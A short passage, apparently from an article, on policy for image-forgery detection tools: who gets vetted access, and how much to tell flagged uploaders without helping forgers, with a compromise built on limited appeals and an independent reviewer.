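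Under this arrangement, someone could steal a journalist's password, and small newsrooms might struggle to get access. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore want the organisations that vet users to share access widely and provide training, and to lose their own access if they are careless.

It is hardest to decide whether to give reasons to people whose posts were flagged, because some of them are forgers. Vetting doesn't solve this, since a first-time uploader may be an honest photographer who has no reputation yet. Instagram's notice to creators before they post can include the signals Instagram detected, which could help a forger for the same reason it helps a photographer.

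One compromise is to tell everyone what type of evidence led to a flag on their own work, but to withhold details that could help forgers unless the person appeals. Each account could make only a limited number of appeals, and an independent reviewer could examine anything too sensitive to release. Forgers could get around the limit by opening new accounts, but each appeal would take time and reveal the grounds for only one picture. When the stakes are high, such as when a platform cuts off someone's income, the reviewer should disregard any evidence that the accused person has had no real chance to answer.
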